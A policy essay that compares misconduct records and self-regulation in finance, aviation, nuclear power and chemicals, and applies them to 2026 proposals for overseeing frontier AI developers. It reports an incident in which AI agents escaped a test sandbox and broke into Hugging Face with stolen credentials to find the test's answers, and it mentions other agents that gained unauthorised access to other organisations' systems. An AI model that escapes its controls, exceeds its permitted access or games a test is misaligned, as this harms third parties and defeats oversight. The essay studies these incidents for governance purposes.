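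About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) reported in an earlier draft that 44 percent of those who do are hired elsewhere in the industry within a year, usually at a less reputable firm and for about 10 percent less pay. As a result, about three-quarters of advisers who commit misconduct are still in the industry a year later, according to Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*. They think some firms can hire offenders because their clients don't know that BrokerCheck exists or can't interpret it. Gelman and Shoham (2026) found that advisers without a record tend to leave firms where misconduct is common, which leaves those firms with a larger share of offenders.

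Publicity about firms may work better than records of individuals. The 2016 draft named the 20 firms with the highest rates of misconduct. Their share of advisers with a record later fell from about 12.3 to 11 percent, while the share at the next 20 firms, which the draft didn't name, hardly changed, Egan said in the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024). The most extreme firms in any ranking tend to move back towards the average, so publicity may not explain the whole fall. A firm can also improve its figures by letting offenders leave for a rival.

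Brokers can also ask an arbitrator to erase a complaint. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016, covering about 12 percent of complaints by customers and firms. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with an erased complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which means many of the erased complaints contained useful information.

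Erasing a complaint also seems to make later misconduct more likely. FINRA draws up the list of possible arbitrators at random, so some brokers get a more lenient list than others. Honigsberg and Jacob used this randomness to separate the effect of erasure from the kind of broker who seeks it. Brokers who won erasure later had more years with new complaints than similar brokers who lost. They were also more likely to keep their jobs. FINRA punishes repeat offenders more harshly, but it would treat these brokers' next offence as if the erased one hadn't happened. Since FINRA tightened the process in 2023, arbitrators must agree unanimously to erase a complaint.

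A broker can also escape a disciplinary record by moving to work overseen by a different regulator. In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed rules that would make it harder for firms to employ brokers with serious records, and thousands of those brokers left. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson traced them in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (2025) and found that 98 percent were registered to sell insurance, under state regulators who usually watched them less closely. One former broker, whom FINRA had barred in 2008 over false account statements, still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida in 2022.

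These systems suggest that a record is worth keeping if the same subjects cause trouble repeatedly, someone is required to report it, the subjects can't take on new identities, and the people who check the record act on it. BrokerCheck has fairly good reporting but loses track of people who change regulators. The Data Bank has plenty of information that boards don't use.

### What AI companies must report

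Three American states have passed laws on reporting frontier AI incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The table compares these rules with the best-known voluntary database.

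| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious harm to health, property, basic rights or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |
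| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms, mostly from news reports | None | Everyone |

An incident report to California need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the law as posted on Counsel Stack. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), which is a small amount for a frontier developer.

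The public will get a yearly summary, the first due on 1 January 2027. It will leave out company names, so readers won't learn which models were dangerous, as Johnson (2025) pointed out. It will also combine the incidents, so if it counts twelve, readers won't know whether twelve companies had one each or one company had them all. A record is most useful for spotting repeat offenders, and only the state will be able to use this one that way.

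The state may not have much to summarise, since even the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack caused too little harm to qualify and happened during the kind of safety test that the law excludes. At a hearing in August, the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, leaving it to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

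The law may soon cover more. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also argues that California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

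An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request could help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. Expensive safety requirements do carry that risk, but a duty to tell the state when a developer's model breaks into someone else's computers costs little to obey, and OpenAI would have been among the first companies to file a report.

Voluntary databases of AI incidents do publish names. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,000 incidents since 2020 and lists the alleged developer, the company that used the system and the people it harmed. But its editors can't demand documents, and they mostly learn about incidents that have already reached the news. If an AI agent escapes its controls inside a company, the incident will appear in the database only if the company or an employee discloses it.

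### Whose record should it be?

A record could follow the engineer, the company, the version of the model or the individual AI agent.

Engineers have the most stable identity, since they keep their names when they change jobs. But nobody has shown that AI incidents recur with the same engineers, as complaints do with the same brokers. A company could also protect itself by letting a junior employee take the blame. Individual disciplinary records make more sense for the few people with the power to stop a release, and only after a tribunal has found them at fault.

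AI companies can pay for the damage and change how they work, and there are few enough frontier developers to track. But nearly all of them may soon have entries. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Counting entries could also mislead. If one company has 10 incidents and notices 9, while another has 20 and notices 4, the second has twice as many incidents but fewer than half as many entries.

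Disciplinary records would need to identify model versions, because every copy of a version can share the same fault. But a version may be out of use within a year, and a developer can give its successor a new name. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A public record can't identify a model that has no public name, so developers would have to give each version a permanent number before using it internally, and say which earlier models it came from. Testers could then use an older model's entry to decide what to check in its successor, though the entry wouldn't prove that the successor had the same fault.

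An individual agent is usually too short-lived to be worth tracking. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and 700 separate records would be no more useful than one. A record of how the agents were set up, including their tools, permissions and safeguards, would help more. If a bank gives a sound model access to accounts the model shouldn't touch, the bank should have an entry too.

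So it makes the most sense to file each incident under the company responsible and make the record searchable by model version. Here is how an entry for the Hugging Face attack might look in December 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model |
| Set-up | Internal test of hacking ability; OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards against cyberattacks |
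| Date | Public disclosure in July 2026 |
| Event | Agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials to look for the test's answers |
| Harm | Unauthorised access to another company's systems; no known injuries; in July it was unclear whether the agents took customer data |
| Evidence | Accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face; a limited outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research |
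| Finding | None |
| Adjudicator | None; California's attorney general has announced an investigation |
| Remedy | No public body has ordered one |
| OpenAI's reply | The incident shows a need for better alignment of its models, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring |
| Hugging Face's reply | It detected and stopped the intrusion itself |
| Next review | When the attorney general reports, or after six months |

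The entry includes no finding on whether OpenAI was careless, because nobody with legal powers has made one yet. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The entry should make clear that the facts are largely undisputed but the question of blame is still open.

Honigsberg and Jacob concluded that regulators should do more to check complaints before publishing them and rely less on erasing them later. A regulator that keeps disciplinary records for AI should do the same, especially since rivals would have a motive to file weak complaints. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the regulator could mark it as withdrawn and explain why. A developer such as OpenAI could add a reply but couldn't edit the finding.

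The record would still help only if people checked it. Most people who use a chatbot will never look up its developer, just as most investors probably don't look up their broker. Insurers and large business customers are more likely to check. A government could also require its own agencies to check the record before buying an AI system, as American hospitals must check the Data Bank before appointing a doctor.

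### Would companies stop reporting?

The main objection to disciplinary records is that people hide mistakes when reporting them brings punishment. Aviation took this problem seriously after 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

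The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA discovers an unintentional violation by other means, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, though nobody can separate their effect on safety from that of better aircraft and training.

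Aviation also keeps disciplinary records. In 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. The captain had failed several flight tests, and the airline hadn't known about all of them when it hired him. Congress then ordered a national database of pilots' records, including failed tests, which airlines must check before they let a newly hired pilot fly. Pilots can still report near misses in confidence.

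AI could have both systems too, though anonymity would be harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of airline pilots. Anyone who followed the news would recognise OpenAI in an account of the Hugging Face attack, even with the names removed. A confidential channel might work better for employees, who could report a near miss without their managers finding out who they were.

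California's reports aren't public enough to help customers, and they lack the protections that NASA's reports have. The attorney general can see them and seek penalties if a company broke its own safety rules. A company with an embarrassing near miss therefore has a reason to decide that the incident falls just below the reporting threshold.

A better dividing line might be whether the incident affected anyone outside the company. If an agent gets out of its test environment but goes no further, the developer is often the only one who knows, so a promise of confidentiality could bring in reports that nobody would otherwise see. Once the agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may discover it anyway, as Hugging Face did. Confidentiality then benefits the public much less, and the incident should go on the public record.

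## Could AI companies police one another through a supervised body?

American nuclear power companies own and fund an organisation that inspects and grades their plants and collects their reports of near misses. A few other industries have also tried to police whole firms, with mixed results. In 2026, several people proposed a similar organisation for frontier AI developers.

### The nuclear industry's private inspector

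In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators worked out the problem in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had never heard about the Davis-Besse case, misread their instruments, and about half the reactor core melted. Before the end of 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that lessons from one plant would reach the others.

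About every two years, an INPO team of around 20 people, many on loan from other companies, spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators work, question staff and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives see one another's at a closed annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this practice in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the fear that another meltdown anywhere could lead the government to close every reactor.

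The companies also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Their jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. If a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

Even so, INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing review of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. Pressure from other companies worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

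A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and owners make more money when a reactor keeps running. Still, both INPO and the NRC missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

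### A pledge with no penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But no outsider checked whether they did, and the association had no real way to punish those that didn't.

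Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

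In two 2013 studies covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants whose owners had joined released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants whose owners hadn't. But membership cut accidents by about 69 percent. Companies may have cared more about accidents because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, while a slow leak may go unnoticed.

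The association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. Those two studies end too early to show whether it helped, and research on later years hasn't settled the question.

### The brokers' regulator

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), grew out of a 1938 law that let brokers form associations to regulate themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door", according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975 and, from 1983, generally required brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO).

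The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. That kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at or above two-eighths of a dollar, or 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again paid the dealers at least $250 instead of as little as $125.

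The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police these dealers, some of whom had harassed colleagues who offered better prices. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It also separated regulation from running the market and put more members of the public on its board. In 2007, the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

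FINRA can fine firms and expel them, but critics still call it lenient. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved a new "restricted" label meant to warn investors, but FINRA gave it to none of them in the label's first year. SLCG advises firms that handle securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding FINRA too lenient.

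### When will rivals police each other?

Suppose two AI companies can each spend a month on extra safety tests before a launch. Their profits, in millions of dollars, depend on what both do:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 100 | 70 |
| Company skips the tests | 120 | 90 |

Both would be better off if both tested than if neither did, but each makes $20 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. A promise to test won't change this. A fine will, if the chance of getting caught times the fine is more than $20 million. If a regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed:

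$20 million ÷ 0.25 = $80 million

Responsible Care had no such penalty. The NASD had penalties and compulsory membership but still failed, because its dealers profited together from the conduct they were supposed to punish. INPO's members, by contrast, stood to lose from one another's mistakes.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | NASD before 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can't easily stay out | Yes | No | Yes, from 1983 |
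| Someone outside the firm inspects it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bad results cost the firm something | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but enforcement was weak |
| Members lose when another member misbehaves | Yes | For accidents more than pollution | No, for wide price gaps |
| A government regulator will act if the body doesn't | Yes | Not to enforce the codes | Yes, but slowly |

Three cases can't prove that all five conditions are necessary. But they suggest that an AI body would be strict about practices that risk a disaster, which could bring a crackdown on every company, and lenient about those that benefit them all. For example, every developer might prefer a high threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability.

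INPO's members also had less to lose by sharing their mistakes than AI companies do. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could tell one another about mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers.

### The plans of 2026

Frontier developers already have a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and information about risks. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) proposes that Congress turn the forum into a self-regulatory organization (SRO). A new agency would supervise it, and every developer above a certain size would have to join. If a model scored too high on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to run further tests and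 fix any problems they revealed before releasing it. The forum could suspend a model that a company released without doing this.

Google published its own version in June, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Its "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, would first oversee yearly audits of whether each company had followed its own published safety framework, and would add common standards later. The rules would list in advance the sets of documents auditors would see, companies could respond to problems before the audit report was final, and the report wouldn't be public. These limits would protect trade secrets, but the advance list would also let companies know exactly where auditors will look.

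Google's examples of this kind of regulator include the American Medical Association and the PCAOB. But the AMA is a voluntary association that can't take away a doctor's licence, and Congress created the PCAOB because auditors had failed to regulate themselves.

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Under his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis wanted it running within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

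"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over a model the day before launch and still comply. A review before release would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC. The month before, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at officials' request. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg report, both companies called these interventions excessive, and the plan would have given them and Wall Street firms a say in the standards.

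| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent-linked plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Write binding rules; require tests before release | Oversee audits of companies' own frameworks, then of common standards | Test models before release, voluntarily at first | Vet models; tests unclear |
| Funding | Fees from AI companies | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Board | One seat per company, plus independent directors | Independent and industry directors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unclear |
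| Sanctions | Suspend a model, fine a company or bar it from operating | None specified | None at first; later, no release in the US | Unclear |
| Supervisor | A new agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government | SEC |

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic chief Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to a supervised industry body. He wanted the agency to have the power, from its first day, to block a release.

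*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a late-July follow-up, changed some important details. Companies would elect the industry's directors instead of each having a seat, and independent directors would outnumber them by two or three. Models would have to pass safety tests even if companies used them only internally. The staff who sign off those tests could need a licence from the SRO.

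The government's version soon stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce its standards. The White House accord commitments that Stan lists don't include joining such a body.

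The plan closest to launch is also the weakest, because it has no supervisor, no compulsory membership and, so far, no known penalties. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had warned in July that a voluntary scheme needs a clear and precise plan for becoming compulsory.

### Who would write the standards?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those developers, but a smaller rival is also likely to notice unfair rules first.

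Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following the rules wouldn't keep many rivals out. That argument is convincing today, but it depends on how a frontier model is defined. Google and Thomas would start with models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Suppose such a model costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. After five years, training one would cost about $3 million, and a fixed threshold would cover many startups. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor change the threshold, while Hassabis would leave the definition to the standards body.

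Small companies that adapt someone else's model face a related problem. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, counts the computing power used for both the original training and later changes. A startup that substantially changed a large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer even if it had spent very little itself.

Rules can also shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, however much their developers spend on safety. No open-weight developer could comply with a rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Developers of closed models shouldn't write that rule alone. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Thomas would remove open-weight models from the SRO's authority. Under that plan, the supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests,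 and American companies that offered those models to customers would have to promise that they hadn't weakened the models' safeguards.

Companies could influence the standards through money as well as votes. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose investments they rated. They don't want AI companies to pay for the standards, though companies could fund shared testing equipment. They would also tie funding to access in long-term agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

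Thomas now suggests a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would make it much harder for one developer to cut off the body's funding, as the big accounting firms once did to the board that oversaw them.

Even a fair and well-funded body might look only for the harms its members take seriously. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a regulator that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes a similar complaint about Google's plan. But a body that tried to regulate everything AI affects would probably do most of it badly. Thomas would limit the body to catastrophic risks, and Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations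 if public regulators do the rest.

### A dozen members instead of 3,000

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen, and the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has three founders. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, so those two companies' votes might not be independent.

Thomas sees an advantage in small numbers, because a supervisor can watch a dozen companies closely, whereas Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud cost clients billions of dollars, could hide among thousands of brokers. But the number of brokers didn't matter much in Madoff's case, because he was a well-known former chairman of Nasdaq and the SEC had received several detailed warnings.

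Having so few developers also makes punishment harder. If FINRA expels a brokerage, its customers can move to one of thousands of others. If an AI body suspended a leading developer's main model, hospitals, banks and government offices might lose a tool they used every day. The company and the board would both know this, so smaller penalties, such as extra tests, closer monitoring or a delay to the next release, would be more believable.

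### Can a private body have this much power?

Congress can let private bodies help regulate an industry, but government officials must keep the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

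The Cato Institute commentary points out that a private regulator needs close government supervision to be lawful, but each added approval or appeal reduces the speed that made it attractive. A body that finds a dangerous model may have to leave it running until an agency agrees to suspend it. Congress could solve much of this problem by letting the private body do the tests and giving the agency power to order emergency suspensions itself.

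Cato would also split the work among several private bodies. One might test for cyber risks, supervised by the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks, supervised by the health department. Each supervisor would understand its subject. But a single general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies, and companies could try to have their models reviewed by the most lenient one.

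The Washington Legal Foundation's *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) raises the more basic objection that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law through people whom neither the president nor a department head appointed. If the courts agree, they may also reject a similar body for AI.

The PCAOB suggests a way round this objection. The SEC appoints its board, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement in 2010 while striking down limits on removing members. The PCAOB also weakens one of Thomas's main arguments for an SRO, that Congress won't let an ordinary agency pay engineers around $1 million a year. It is a nonprofit that can pay more than the civil service and collects fees from industry, yet practising auditors have no seats on its board. An AI regulator could likewise pay higher salaries and collect industry fees without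 giving AI companies board seats.

Supervision exposes the body to political control. Thomas wants only the SRO's own board to have the power to remove board members, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The SEC's replacement of nearly the whole PCAOB board shows the risk. But Morgan objects to a board that no official can appoint or remove.

### When safety agreements break competition law

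Competition law is a more immediate problem for companies that go ahead without Congress. If rivals agree not to sell a product, American courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it did any good. In some cases they apply the "rule of reason" instead and weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, O'Keefe (2021) suggests that an agreement not to build unsafe AI might qualify for more favourable antitrust treatment if it came from a professional body, didn't directly affect prices or output, and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge whether a model is safe. The agreement would have to benefit customers, not just protect other people. This is awkward for AI safety because a customer who wants to attack a power grid may be well served by a model that helps them do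 it.

An agreement can fail in court even when it gets the more favourable treatment, a full weighing of its effects. This happened in O'Keefe's closest parallel, the American Medical Association's rule against working with chiropractors. An appeals court said in 1983 that the rule deserved this treatment, but a judge ruled the AMA's boycott illegal in 1987, and the decision survived appeal.

Courts look more favorably on technical standards when experts write them and nobody with a financial interest can control the process. In 1980 a standards association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring, but makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, which failed by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that competition law applied to the steel pipe makers' campaign.

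A shared test for whether a model can write dangerous computer viruses would probably carry fairly low legal risk under these rules. An agreement to delay every new model by six months would carry much more, although it might do more for safety. Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown would need legal protection, preferably a law that lets companies cooperate on safety under a government agency's supervision. Thomas suggests that, until Congress passes such a law, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect participants from competition law. The companies' plan for a body without government oversight has no such protection.

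### Whom would the body protect?

The test for capture gives very different results for the companies' own plan and for a supervised SRO like the one Thomas proposed in July.

| Question | The companies' own body, as reported in September | Supervised SRO with an independent majority |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm? | Yes for break-ins by AI agents; mostly predicted for biological weapons | The same |
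| Binds incumbents? | Only those that join and stay | Yes, including models they use internally |
| Outsiders judge? | Perhaps, through certified auditors | Mostly |
| Enforced after entry? | Unclear | Yes, if the supervisor is willing to act |

The first body could still help companies share near misses and agree on common tests, which would make results easier to compare. But a member that disliked a finding could leave, and a customer might mistake the body's approval for a government inspection.

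A supervised SRO would be harder to capture at the start, but its members would have years to influence their supervisor. In the Washington Examiner piece, Joseph Hoefer proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. The SRO would have to show by then that it had improved security without becoming a cartel. To judge that, Congress would need records of which companies had failed tests, how the SRO responded and how often it ruled against its largest members.
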